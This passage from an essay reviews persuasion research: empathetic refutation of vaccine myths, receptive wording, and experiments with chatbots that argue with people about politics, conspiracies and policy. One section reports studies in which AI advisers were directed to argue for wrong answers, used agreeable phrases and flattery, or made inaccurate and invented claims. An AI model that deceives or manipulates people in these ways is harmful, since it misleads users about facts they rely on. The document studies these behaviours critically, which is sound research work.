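4. **Inform.** The doctor gives facts about the disease and the vaccine.

Someone who thinks doctors overuse vaccines may be worried about unnecessary medicine in general. A doctor can agree that some drugs are overprescribed and still say that this isn't true of vaccines. *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* (Fasce, Mustață and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to affirm a patient. Acknowledging a partial truth is the only one that concedes any part of the patient's claim; the others are offering praise, accepting the patient's perspective, and treating the patient's feelings as normal.

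Applied to the mother, who has already explained her concern, the remaining steps might produce this reply:

> You're right that his diagnosis came only weeks after the shot, and it makes sense that you want to protect your daughter from whatever caused his autism. But the vaccine didn't cause it. Children get the first dose at about the age when signs of autism start to show, so some diagnoses will follow the shot by coincidence, and large studies have found no link. The vaccine would protect her from measles, which can cause pneumonia and brain damage.

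This contains nearly all the evidence in the blunt rebuttal. What it adds is mostly in the first sentence.

### Testing the interview against plain refutation

The main tests are four randomized experiments from 2022 with 2,545 people, most of them negative or undecided about vaccines. Holford's report covers them, and the published version is *The Empathetic Refutational Interview to tackle vaccine misconceptions*. In three of the experiments, participants read an exchange between a fictional patient and a doctor. In one example, the patient complained that the authorities now recommend vaccines for every minor illness. Depending on the group, the doctor answered in one of three ways:

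- A brief assertion that the COVID-19 vaccines are safe and effective, with no argument.
- An affirming refutation, which agreed that nobody wants to overuse medicine and that diseases can seem mild, then explained that people can't know in advance how badly a disease will affect them.
- A plain refutation, which opened with "That's not true" and gave the same explanation in colder language.

Among 1,100 people in Britain, the doctor's affirming reply scored 5.2 out of 7 for how compelling it was, against 3.7 for the reply that only made an assertion (*d* = 0.92). Participants also supported the affirming reply more (4.9 against 4.2), and this advantage was larger among people with negative or neutral opinions of the COVID-19 vaccine. But their support for the patient's argument and their own attitudes to vaccination didn't differ according to which reply they had read.

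In another experiment, with 519 unvaccinated people in Britain, the affirming doctor also earned more trust and made people more willing to hear more. Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of concession. Only the affirming doctor had given reasons, and those alone could explain the difference.

The most useful experiment included the plain refutation and had 700 participants, all Americans who didn't have a positive view of COVID-19 vaccines. Two groups read the brief assertion, and one of them then read a page of facts about disease risks and herd immunity, the protection people get when most of those around them are immune. A third group read the plain refutation and a fourth read an affirming one, both followed by the same page. The researchers pooled the doctor's ratings from the two assertion groups.

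| What participants read | Support for the doctor's reply (1 to 7) | Trust in the doctor (1 to 5) | Change in vaccine acceptance (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion only | 3.05 | 2.56 | +0.02 |
| Assertion, then facts | 3.05 | 2.56 | +0.15 |
| Plain refutation, then facts | 3.19 | 2.84 | +0.09 |
| Affirming refutation, then facts | 3.83 | 3.03 | +0.13 |

People supported the affirming reply more than the plain one, a statistically significant difference. The affirming doctor also scored slightly higher on trust, openness and how compelling the reply was, but chance could explain those differences. Fasce and colleagues later wrote that affirming replies had done better than unsympathetic refutations on all four ratings, which overstates this result.

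Vaccine acceptance rose by about the same small amount in all three groups that read the facts. On this evidence, people receive a doctor's correction more warmly when the doctor concedes something, but neither the concession nor the refutation raises acceptance measurably more than the facts alone. Even the warmer reception may not be due to the concession, because the affirming reply also used friendlier wording.

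In the University of Bristol's *Pioneering research reveals empathetic communication can help overcome vaccine hesitancy*, Stephan Lewandowsky, who coordinated the project, said that affirmation makes people comfortable enough to process corrective information. If so, people who read the affirming refutation should have changed their attitudes more than people who read the plain one, but they didn't. However, they were reading about someone else's appointment. A patient who hears "That's not true" from their own doctor has more reason to feel attacked, so affirmation could matter more in person.

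Asking people to explain themselves had mixed results. In the first experiment, 226 unvaccinated people either explained step by step how they had come to support an argument against vaccines or just listed their reasons. Those who explained became less confident that they could justify their position. Two later experiments failed to reproduce this, which adds to the doubts about the illusion of explanatory depth. Asking for an explanation didn't strengthen people's support on average, but it may have led some people to quit. In the American experiment, 47 people dropped out of the two groups that had to write explanations, compared with 6 in the two groups that didn't. Both refutation groups wrote explanations, so the dropouts probably have little effect on the comparison between plain and affirming replies, but they make the comparison with facts alone less reliable.

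### The interview in real consultations

Fasce and colleagues tested the method in doctors' offices in Romania, which has some of the lowest vaccination rates in Europe. They trained some family doctors in the empathetic refutational interview and others in motivational interviewing, and left a third group untrained. The 30 doctors then talked with 334 patients who were hesitant about the HPV or flu vaccine.

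Willingness to vaccinate rose most among patients whose doctors had learned the refutational interview, but those patients had also started out the least willing. After the researchers adjusted for this and for differences between doctors, these patients were still half a standard deviation more willing than patients of untrained doctors. The difference for motivational interviewing was 0.38 standard deviations, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither method had a clear effect on general attitudes to vaccines after the same adjustments.

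More patients made vaccination appointments when their doctor had learned motivational interviewing. This may be because refutation addresses false beliefs while motivational interviewing helps people act, but the study had too few doctors to establish that. It also had no doctors trained only to refute claims, so although this kind of training probably helps, the study doesn't show that concession is the reason.

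None of these experiments used a chatbot. A language model could easily follow the four steps, and it could look for the true part of an argument, which a busy doctor might miss. But patients may value a concession from their own doctor partly because they know and trust that doctor, so a chatbot's concessions may not have the same effect.

### Acknowledgment from persuaders who are wrong

If people take concessions as a sign of fairness, a dishonest persuader has a reason to make them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an adviser for up to five minutes. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, and it was sometimes the wrong one. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in three experiments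 and either GPT-5 or another participant in a fourth.

The researchers then used a language model to label all 3,563 conversations. Advisers acknowledged the other person's view in 52 percent of them, with phrases such as "that's a common thought". Language models did this more often when arguing for the wrong answer, with an odds ratio of 1.68. For example, if the rate were 45 percent when models argued for the right answer, it would be about 58 percent when they argued for the wrong one.

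The difference need not reflect a deceptive tactic. When a model argues for the wrong answer against someone who disagrees, that person has the right answer and may have good reasons for it, so the model has more to acknowledge. The analysis accounted for whether people disagreed with the model at the start, but not for how good their reasons were. Models arguing for the wrong answer also used mathematics less, perhaps because they had no valid calculation to offer, and may have relied more on being agreeable.

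Acknowledgment didn't appear to make the advisers more persuasive. Conversations that contained it were less likely to end in agreement, but the link was not significant after the researchers accounted for other features of the conversation, including how much the person resisted. Advisers may have used acknowledgment more when they were failing to persuade. Flattery was associated with success even when it came in the adviser's first message, but advisers weren't randomly assigned to flatter, so the flattery may not have caused the success.

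A phrase like "I can see why you'd think that" is therefore weak evidence of good faith. With the illustrative figures of 45 and 58 percent, someone who first thinks a model is equally likely to be right or wrong should put the chance that it is wrong at 56 percent after hearing such a phrase. The phrase therefore gives little reason to distrust a polite chatbot and no reason to trust it.

A specific admission that counts against the speaker's own case should be better evidence of honesty than a polite phrase. If the chatbot tells the mother that MMR can occasionally cause a seizure, she can check that fact, and it makes the chatbot's case harder to argue. The labels in this study didn't separate such admissions from polite phrases, so the study can't show whether honest persuaders make more of them. A skilled deceiver could also admit small truths to make a large falsehood easier to believe.

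Giving up was a much clearer sign of a wrong answer than acknowledgment was. Language models abandoned their assigned answer in 8 percent of the conversations where it was wrong, but in only one of the 1,467 where it was right. Nearly half of these reversals involved one question about a sourdough starter, whose wrong answer was especially hard to defend. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, even though its assigned answer was often wrong, so users can't count on a newer model to abandon a false claim when they question it.

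## Conversational receptiveness: wording that makes disagreement less threatening

In the vaccine experiments with a fictional doctor, readers may have preferred the affirming reply as much for its kinder words as for its concession. Research on conversational receptiveness focuses on wording. A message is receptive when its wording shows willingness to engage thoughtfully with an opposing view.

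Receptiveness is a property of the text, so a reader or a computer program can judge it without knowing what the writer intended. Someone who badly wants to understand the other side may still sound dismissive, and a language model can produce receptive wording whether or not it has any attitude toward the reader.

### Which words sound receptive

Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, let people on the receiving end of an argument decide which words count. They built their measure in four steps:

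1. A writer reads a message from someone who disagrees about a controversial issue, such as how universities should handle accusations of sexual assault, and writes a short reply.
2. Other people who disagree with the writer rate how receptive the reply is.
3. A program counts features of the reply, such as negations and phrases of agreement.
4. A statistical model finds the weight for each feature that best predicts the ratings, and drops features that add little.

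Anyone can look up the model's weights and see why a reply got its score. The first version used 543 replies. A follow-up paper, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, describes a larger version that used replies from 2,860 writers and ratings from 5,454 people.

To test the larger version, the researchers gave it pairs of replies and checked whether it picked the one that people had rated as more receptive. It did so 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Readers often disagree about a message of 70 words, and individual raters agreed with the other raters only 60.6 percent of the time. The model therefore predicts other people's reactions about as well as a typical reader does. Models that measured politeness or positive emotion were right only about 54 or 55 percent of the time.

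| Feature | Typical wording | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "I agree", "you're right" | about +0.26 |
| Acknowledgment | "I understand", "I get" | about +0.26 |
| Marking a view as one's own | "I think", "in my opinion" | about +0.04 |
| Hedges | "sometimes", "maybe" | about +0.04 |
| Positive emotion | "great", "not bad" | +0.03 |
| Giving reasons | "because", "therefore" | −0.004 |
| Negative emotion | "terrible", "not good" | −0.006 |
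| Open disagreement | "I don't agree" | −0.02 |
| Limiting words | "just", "only", "simply" | −0.05 |
| Negation | "did not", "never" | −0.07 |

By these weights, one "I understand" raises the score about as much as six hedges. Negation lowers it the most, partly because people use it so often. A one-page guide from Northwestern University advises limiting "because" and "therefore" as well, but those words lower the score by almost nothing here, and people correcting a false belief need them to explain why it is false.

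People don't easily find these features on their own. According to slides from the Harvard Kennedy School, people who are told to sound more receptive become polite and formal instead of engaging with the other view. A chatbot could make the same mistake by thanking the mother for her question and then writing "With respect, the vaccine does not cause autism."

### Rewriting the blunt rebuttal

Yeomans and colleagues turned the main features into a "receptiveness recipe" for writers. LifeLabs Learning's *Conversational receptiveness*, an article from a workplace training company, says the training takes five minutes. Each part of the recipe suggests a change to the blunt rebuttal about MMR:

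1. Acknowledge the other person's view. The blunt reply mentions the nephew only to dismiss his case as evidence. The chatbot can begin with "I understand that your nephew's diagnosis came within weeks of his shot."
2. Point out agreement. The chatbot and the mother both want her daughter to be safe, so it can say that it agrees with her about this.
3. Hedge. The chatbot can offer a guess about why the vaccine looks responsible, and mark it as a guess with "perhaps".
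4. Use positive statements in place of negations. "Does not cause autism" can become "the claim that MMR causes autism is false", which is just as definite. "Found no link" can become a statement about how common autism is in the two groups of children.

The result might read:

> I understand that your nephew's diagnosis came within weeks of his shot, and I agree that your daughter's safety comes first. Perhaps the timing makes the vaccine look responsible. But the claim that MMR causes autism is false. It comes from a 1998 paper with seriously flawed methods, and large studies since then have found autism about equally common in vaccinated and unvaccinated children. Children get the first dose at about the age when signs of autism start to show, so some diagnoses will follow the shot by coincidence. Your nephew's case doesn't change that evidence. The vaccine protects against measles, which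 can cause pneumonia, brain damage and death. Your daughter is at risk of measles until she has the shot.

The new version contains the same facts as the blunt reply but is about 50% longer. It keeps "death" and "brain damage", even though negative words lower the score slightly, because the mother needs to know what measles can do.

Language models can do this kind of rewriting in bulk. *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (2024) used them to reframe Reddit replies with six strategies for receptive wording, and suggests that a website could offer such revisions to users whose posts seem unreceptive. People may need such continuing help. In *Conversational Receptiveness*, a 2022 talk about their later work, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues compared the recipe with software that gave writers immediate feedback on their wording. Both made the 1,104 participants more receptive, but the recipe's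 effect faded over time while the effect of the feedback grew.

### Receptive wording between people

For the 2020 paper, the researchers paired American government and nonprofit executives who disagreed about the death penalty, public sector unions or police brutality. The 119 pairs argued by online chat for about 20 minutes. Executives whose messages scored as more receptive got better ratings from their partners as potential teammates, advisers and representatives of their workplace. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict their partners' ratings, so writers seem to be poor judges of how they come across.

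The same paper includes a study of arguments between Wikipedia editors. As Braver Angels' *The Right Way to Talk across Divides* explains, the researchers compared discussions that contained a personal attack with attack-free discussions of the same article, of similar length and date. Editors who wrote more receptively were less likely to be attacked. Matching by article removes some alternative explanations, but two disputes over one article can differ in how bitter they are, and editors probably find it easier to be receptive in a mild one.

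Receptive wording might also backfire. Someone who hedges and acknowledges the other side may look unsure, which could encourage an opponent to argue harder. The follow-up paper tested whether people do argue harder or become more receptive themselves.

The researchers went back to the executives' chats and found that partners' receptiveness scores were unrelated in the first round, before either had read the other's messages, and then became more alike. Executives who started less receptive than their partner rose by 0.14 on the model's scale, while those who started more receptive fell by only 0.02. The researchers infer that the more receptive partner had more influence.

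But the same two numbers could appear even if neither partner had more influence than the other. Executives became 0.06 more receptive on average between the first and last rounds. If unusually high and low first scores also moved 0.08 back toward the average, low starters would rise by 0.14 and high starters would fall by 0.02. The growing similarity between partners is better evidence that receptiveness spreads.

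A randomized experiment provides stronger evidence. Researchers taught the recipe to about half of 729 liberals and conservatives, then had all of them reply to a political message from the other side. Next, 2,328 people who shared the original author's politics each read one of these replies and answered it. Training made the writers' replies far more receptive (*d* = 1.44). It also made the answers to those replies more receptive (*d* = 0.31), even though the people answering had no training. On the model's scale, the second increase was about a seventh of the first.

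The researchers estimate that 45 percent of this effect came from imitation, such as answering a hedge with a hedge, and another 38 percent from replying with a different receptive feature, such as answering a hedge with agreement. Readers of the receptive replies also thought better of the writer and of other people with the writer's politics. On average, then, receptive writers did not get a harsher response.

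None of this shows that receptive wording changes minds. In the 2020 experiment with the recipe, readers judged the receptive messages more persuasive, but people can call a message persuasive without changing their view. In *Beyond persuasion*, Minson, Hagmann and Luo tested persuasion by having supporters of COVID-19 vaccines write to people who were hesitant about them. They told the writers either to be as persuasive as possible or to use receptive wording. The receptive writers were as persuasive as those told to persuade. They also seemed more reasonable and trustworthy than people who wrote in their natural tone, and hesitant readers were more interested in their views on other topics.

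The researchers also arranged 15-minute live conversations in which they told everyone on the pro-vaccine side to persuade their partner, and they gave some pairs the receptiveness training as well. In another study, people were 50 percent more willing to talk about vaccines with someone who disagreed once they had learned about receptive wording and knew that the other person had too. This is encouraging for the mother's chances of a second conversation, but chatbot users don't normally get receptiveness training first.

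Wording probably matters more in text than in speech. In *Speaking Makes Disagreement More Constructive Than Writing*, Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans randomly assigned people who disagreed with each other to either speak or write, in 1,842 conversations. Those who spoke felt they understood each other better, reported less conflict and ended up closer in their views. They also used more receptive wording. Receptiveness was a stronger predictor of how well a conversation went in writing than in speech, perhaps because readers can't hear a friendly tone of voice. Even so, 84 percent of people said they would rather write than speak when they expected a disagreement.

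A text-based chatbot may therefore gain more from careful wording than a person on a doorstep does. It is less clear whether a voice would help a chatbot as much as it helps people, because part of the benefit of speech may come from hearing that the speaker is a thinking person.

### The origin of the 2020 data

Francesca Gino was one of the 2020 paper's five authors. In June 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard University put her on leave and asked for four of her articles to be retracted because of concerns about data tampering. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued the university. The receptiveness paper was not one of the four articles.

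Six of Gino's co-authors, including Minson and Schroeder, then set up a website called Many Co-Authors. For every paper Gino worked on, they asked the authors to say who collected the data and whether they still have it. The site posts the answers without vetting them. For a 2019 negotiation paper that Gino wrote with Minson, Yeomans and Martha Jeong, the other three said Gino did not help collect the data for any of its four studies. Yeomans also announced an independent audit of that paper. These statements don't cover the receptiveness data, so they aren't evidence that it is sound.

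Later research matters more in judging how far to trust the findings. The follow-up paper has public data and code, but it reuses texts from the earlier project, and Gino is also one of its authors. Gino is not an author of the vaccine experiments, the comparison of speech with writing, or the chatbot experiments described next. The evidence that receptive wording improves how people see each other therefore doesn't depend on the 2020 paper alone. The Wikipedia result depends on that paper more heavily, so it deserves more caution.

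### A chatbot that opposes people's strongest views

A chatbot can follow wording instructions more consistently than a person can, so it is useful for testing them. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel report two experiments from early 2025 with American adults. The first included 508 self-identified Democrats and Republicans, and the second 527 people chosen to resemble the general population in age, gender and race.

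Participants rated their views on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. They then explained their most extreme view in at least three sentences, which became the first message in a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They knew that they were talking to an AI and had to send it at least six messages. Hruschka and Appel randomly assigned each person to one of these versions:

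- An unreceptive chatbot argued against the person's view and had instructions to avoid receptive wording and use unreceptive wording instead.
- A receptive chatbot also argued against the view, but with hedges, acknowledgments and few negations. Only the first experiment included it.
- A listening chatbot argued against the view in the same receptive style and added active listening, mainly by asking questions at the end of its messages.
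- A control chatbot had a pleasant conversation about the person's experience with firefighters.

The researchers measured how extreme a view was by its distance from the midpoint of the scale (at most 5 points). Averaged over both experiments, views became more moderate after a chat with the unreceptive chatbot than after the control chat (*d* = 0.28). The listening chatbot had nearly the same effect (*d* = 0.27, or about 0.3 points on that scale).

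The two styles differed much more in how people felt afterwards. The table gives the listening chatbot's advantage as an effect size, *d*.

| Outcome | Compared with the unreceptive chatbot | Compared with the control chat |
|---|---|---|
| More moderate view on the issue | No clear difference | 0.27 |
| Warmth toward people who disagree | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Better opinion of their character | 0.31 | 0.31 |
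| Willingness to talk to a person who disagrees | 0.29 | Not reported |
| Willingness to talk to the same AI again | 1.35 | Not reported |
| Receptive wording in the participant's own messages | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The listening chatbot also increased intellectual humility (*d* = 0.26), the recognition that one's beliefs and knowledge have limits. Hruschka and Appel measured it with statements about, for example, being open to new information that might change one's view.

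Part of the large difference in warmth must have come from the unreceptive chatbot leaving people colder toward opponents than a chat about firefighters did. Warmth was 0.55 higher after the listening chatbot than after the unreceptive one, but only 0.23 higher than after the firefighter chat. The unreceptive chatbot did not worsen ratings of opponents' character, which covered traits such as selfishness and intelligence.

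The receptive chatbot didn't ask questions, so its results help separate the effect of wording from that of listening. People who talked to it felt warmer toward opponents than people who talked to the unreceptive chatbot (*d* = 0.55), but no warmer than people in the control group (*d* = −0.01). In that experiment, receptive wording seems to have prevented a loss of warmth without adding any. Asking questions may have increased warmth, but the receptive and listening chatbots didn't differ clearly enough to establish that, so Hruschka and Appel dropped the receptive one from the second experiment.

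The receptive chatbot had no significant effect on attitudes toward the issue itself. This is weak evidence against receptive wording, because only the first experiment included that chatbot, and on its own that experiment found no significant differences in issue attitudes between any of the four groups. The effects given above for the other two chatbots come from both experiments combined.

Hruschka and Appel propose that the listening chatbot moderates views by making people humbler. People who became humbler tended to moderate their views more, but the correlation was weak (0.18). Humility also seems unlikely to be the main cause because the unreceptive chatbot moderated views just as much. Santoro and colleagues similarly found that good listening by human canvassers made people think harder about a topic without persuading them any further.

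People who talked to the listening chatbot picked up some of its style during the conversation. But in the second experiment, when they then replied to another person's opinion on a different topic, they were no more receptive than the other participants. They said they were more willing to talk to a person who disagreed with them, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but the researchers didn't arrange such conversations.

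The experiments used a small, inexpensive model and short chats, and measured everything immediately afterwards. A more capable model might argue better in either style, and the good feeling could fade within a week, as it did after the conversations with a "Republican" chatbot. The unreceptive chatbot was also instructed to use wording that people find off-putting, so an ordinary chatbot that plainly stated the evidence might do less harm to people's feelings about opponents.

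The model also came up with its own arguments in each chat, so the content could vary along with the wording, unlike in the rewritten MMR reply. One style may have had better arguments, which could hide an effect of wording on people's views. The topics were also political opinions, not questions of fact such as whether MMR causes autism.

### Hedging a fact that isn't in doubt

The recipe was developed on policy disputes, where hedges are often accurate. Nobody can be certain how a university should handle accusations, so "I think" and "perhaps" reflect the writer's actual confidence. However, the LifeLabs Learning article describes the hedging step as using words such as "somewhat" or "might" to "soften factual claims", which can mislead readers when the question is settled.

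Suppose a chatbot has good grounds to be 99 percent sure that MMR doesn't cause autism, but writes that it "probably" doesn't. If the mother takes "probably" to mean 75 percent, she will think there is a one in four chance that the vaccine could give her daughter autism. She could reasonably refuse it on those odds. The chatbot would have been pleasant to talk to but not candid, because it didn't plainly say what it believed.

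"I think" can mislead in the same way. "I think the vaccine is safe" makes a finding from large studies sound like a personal opinion, and the mother may feel her opinion is worth as much.

The natural response is that a chatbot can be receptive without hedging the facts. In the rewritten reply, the chatbot hedges only its guess about why the vaccine looks responsible, and it calls the claim about autism false. Other hedges would also be honest. The chatbot can't know what did cause this boy's autism, and it should say so if she asks. It can also write "I think" before a recommendation, such as talking to her daughter's doctor about her worries.

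The model's weights suggest that leaving facts unhedged should make a message seem only slightly less receptive. A single acknowledgment counts for about as much as six hedges, and so does a true point of agreement. But the experiments tested the features together, whether taught to people or given to a chatbot, so they can't confirm that the approach works as well when only opinions and guesses are hedged.

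A designer could check for dishonest hedging by comparing the chatbot's replies to people with different views. If it tells a father who trusts the vaccine that MMR "does not cause autism", but tells the mother that it "may not", the hedge depends on the reader, not the evidence. Acknowledging her nephew's diagnosis passes this check. The father has no such nephew, so his reply would leave that out, but both replies would give the same facts about the vaccine.

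Readers might take a gentle manner as a sign of doubt, even when a reply doesn't hedge on the facts. Researchers could test this by showing people the blunt and receptive replies and asking how sure the chatbot is that MMR doesn't cause autism. If people think it is less sure in the receptive version, the chatbot could add a plain statement of its confidence, such as "I'm very sure of this", and keep the rest of the wording.

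## Facts or rapport: which changes beliefs in conversations with AI

In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, people's political views shifted about as much after a chat with an unreceptive AI as after one with an AI that listened. Both chatbots argued against the person's view, so the arguments may have caused the change regardless of the chatbot's manner. To test this, researchers have to remove the facts from some conversations and the warmth from others. Costello and colleagues did this with conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts*, and a British team ran much larger experiments on political opinions.

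### What could explain the effect

Suppose the mother who refuses the MMR vaccine talks to a chatbot and comes away less sure that it causes autism. Costello and colleagues group the possible reasons for such a change under three headings:

- **Content:** the AI gave her evidence and reasoning that answered her own grounds for the belief. A human debunker knows only a little of the evidence on all the theories people might name, while a language model can discuss nearly any of them.
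- **Source:** she deferred to the AI because she took it to be neutral or expert.
- **Interaction:** the exchange was patient and free of judgment, so she felt understood and became less defensive.

They also questioned the measurement, because writing out the evidence before the first rating could have affected that rating. The rated statement often included that evidence, so a lower second rating might mean that someone had given up one argument but still believed the theory.

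### Removing one ingredient at a time

Costello and colleagues tested these explanations on 2,193 Americans. In the first experiment, 1,290 people talked with GPT-4 in either a close copy of the original procedure or a version with one feature changed. The second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, compared the full conversation with a single message and with an unrelated chat.

| Experiment | Version | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (0-to-100 scale) |
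|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| 1 | Inform only | The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Brief | The AI had instructions to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| 1 | Debate | Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| 1 | Open aim | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
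| 2 | Baseline | Nothing | 14.6 |
| 2 | Single message | One tailored message replaced the conversation | 11.8 |
| 2 | Control | The conversation was about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the version without facts did clearly worse than the baseline. One other version changed the order of the questions, and a second left people's evidence out of the statement they rated. Belief still fell by 10.3 and 13.3 points, so these features of the measurement don't explain the effect.

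The AI without facts still said that the theory was false. It then used analogies, stories and feelings, and in 91 percent of its first messages it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. Such an AI might tell the mother that the vaccine didn't cause her nephew's autism, that her fear is easy to understand, and that babies too young for the shot depend on other children getting it. It would not mention what researchers found when they compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children.

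Even the 3.8-point fall may overstate the effect of the version without facts, because the first experiment had no control group. If ratings drifted down by 1.4 points, as they did in the second experiment, the version without facts lowered them by only about 2.4 points and the baseline by about 9.5.

The researchers measured rapport by having GPT-4o rate the AI's first messages in each version on 16 strategies, which they combined into five groups. The rapport group included validating the person, finding common ground and attending to the feelings behind the belief. The version without facts scored almost the same on rapport as the baseline. The version that only informed people scored 1.42 standard deviations lower than the baseline, and the brief version scored 1.12 lower. The brief version used about half as many words but made only a third fewer factual claims, because the AI mostly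 dropped the social talk.

Two versions with much less rapport worked about as well as the baseline, while a version with the usual rapport but no facts hardly worked. This is the best evidence that content explains most of the effect on conspiracy beliefs.

Trust in the source seems to help a little. When the researchers pooled their second experiment with the two from 2024, each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, went with about 2 more points of belief change. But the conversations still had an effect of 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. Costello and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much.

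The single message had an estimated 79 percent of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58 to 101 percent. The AI could tailor the message because each participant had already written down what they believed and why. Back-and-forth may add something, but the AI achieved much of the effect without a chance to build rapport over several turns.

### How much rapport could still matter

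These results are evidence against rapport as the main cause of the change, but rapport could still add a little. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. For the version that only informed people, the 95 percent interval ran from 3.7 points worse than the baseline to 4.9 points better. The experiment would probably have missed a 2-point gain from warmth, which would still be worthwhile in a chatbot that talks with millions of people.

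The researchers also never tried to raise rapport above its usual level. The baseline AI was already fairly friendly, and a better listener might have more effect. The rapport scores came from another model's reading of the text, not from asking participants whether they felt understood. In the debate version, participants expected a debate, which differs from talking to someone rude, so the result doesn't show that people are unaffected by hostility.

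In a further analysis, first messages that scored one standard deviation higher on facts and evidence were associated with about 4.9 points more change in belief, and those that scored higher on citing sources and experts with 3.2 points more. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear link to more or less change. This evidence is correlational, so it would hide a real benefit of warmth if the AI wrote more warmly to people whose accounts were more emotional and those people were harder to persuade.

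Participants mostly credited facts and logic when they explained why the AI had persuaded them. That fits the experimental results, but people can misjudge what changed their minds, as the voters who forgot the canvassers' stories probably did.

It is also unclear what "facts" means here. As Costello and colleagues acknowledge, the version without them removed several things that usually occur together: specific evidence, logical argument and citations. For example, the point that faking the moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret is more an argument than a piece of evidence, and it may persuade people just as well.

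### Eight ways to argue about policy

Political opinions depend on values as well as facts, so rapport might matter more in changing them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), with 76,977 adults in Britain and 19 language models. People rated a political position from 0 to 100, talked with an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 positions from the left and right and lasted nine minutes on average.

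The researchers randomly gave the AI one of eight instructions. The plain one told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and this moved people 8.3 points further than a control group. The table compares the other seven instructions with the plain one. The last column gives information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made in a conversation, for the third of the three experiments.

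| Instruction to the AI | Persuasion compared with the plain instruction (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mix several strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Argue like a debater | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Appeal to what others think | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | 2.4 |
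| Plain instruction | 0 | 4.3 |

Instructions that led to more claims were generally more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77. Because there were only eight instructions, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with an average of 0.3 points more persuasion.

But the number of claims can't be all that matters. By that average, the 17 or so extra claims that the information instruction produced in the third experiment should have added about 5 points, but they added 2.8. Additional claims probably do less once someone has heard a dozen. Also, when the AI appealed to what others think, it made nearly as many claims as when it argued like a debater, but it persuaded people less. A statistic about how many neighbours support a policy is easy to check, but it gives little reason to think the policy will work.

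Asking the AI for more information also made it less accurate. In the third experiment, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation under the information instruction, and 62 percent were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. The accuracy of xAI's Grok-3 fell from 73 to 45 percent. The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

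In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, by contrast, a fact-checker found almost nothing false in what the AI said. The AI argued against theories that were mostly false, so it had plenty of true evidence to use. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models a position to defend whether or not the evidence favoured it. An AI that corrects a mistake about MMR also has the evidence on its side, and it needs only a few well-supported claims; the blunt rebuttal to the mother contained fewer than ten.

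The two teams' results on whether conversation itself matters are closer than they seem. Costello and colleagues stress that a single message had most of the effect of a conversation (79 percent), while Hackenburg and colleagues stress that conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message. But if a conversation is 50 percent more persuasive than a message, the message has two-thirds of the conversation's effect, which isn't far from 79 percent. The British messages in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were also short, and the AI didn't always know the reader's reasons.

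### Why the deep-canvassing instruction did poorly

The deep-canvassing instruction had the AI ask open questions, reflect the answers back and give evidence only once it understood the person's view. Participants could leave after two exchanges, so some may have left before they heard much of an argument. The AI also made about two fewer claims per conversation than under the plain instruction. At the average of 0.3 points per claim, that would account for only 0.6 of the 3.5 points by which it trailed the plain instruction in the third experiment. The AI may also have asked questions in place of arguments that aren't counted as factual claims.

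The instruction also differed from what successful canvassers do. It described listening and reflection as the AI's main tool and anecdotes as just one kind of material it could use, but Santoro and colleagues found that human canvassers changed attitudes by telling stories and that listening well added nothing. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against deep canvassing as a whole. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise say their results show only that language models' versions of the psychological strategies were less effective.

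The storytelling instruction required the AI to tell a story about someone it had recently spoken to online, which pushed it to invent one. Readers may have found these stories less convincing than a real person's account.

### Slowing the AI down

If facts matter most, much of an AI's advantage over people should come from how quickly it can supply them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 295 human persuaders in text chats about ten British policies. The human persuaders included world debating champions and professional canvassers, and the best could win £1,000. The researchers didn't tell the people being persuaded whether they were chatting with a human or an AI.

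The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters were still 4.1 points behind after about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

The gap in persuasiveness between the AI and the coached debaters closed when the researchers made the AI write shorter, slower replies. A normal reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second. When the AI had to write about as much as a debater, around 50 words every minute and a half, the estimated difference in persuasiveness was zero, give or take 1.7 points. The AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

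This supports the importance of information, but the limit also reduced rapport. People's ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by 7. The experiment therefore doesn't show that facts account for the whole difference.

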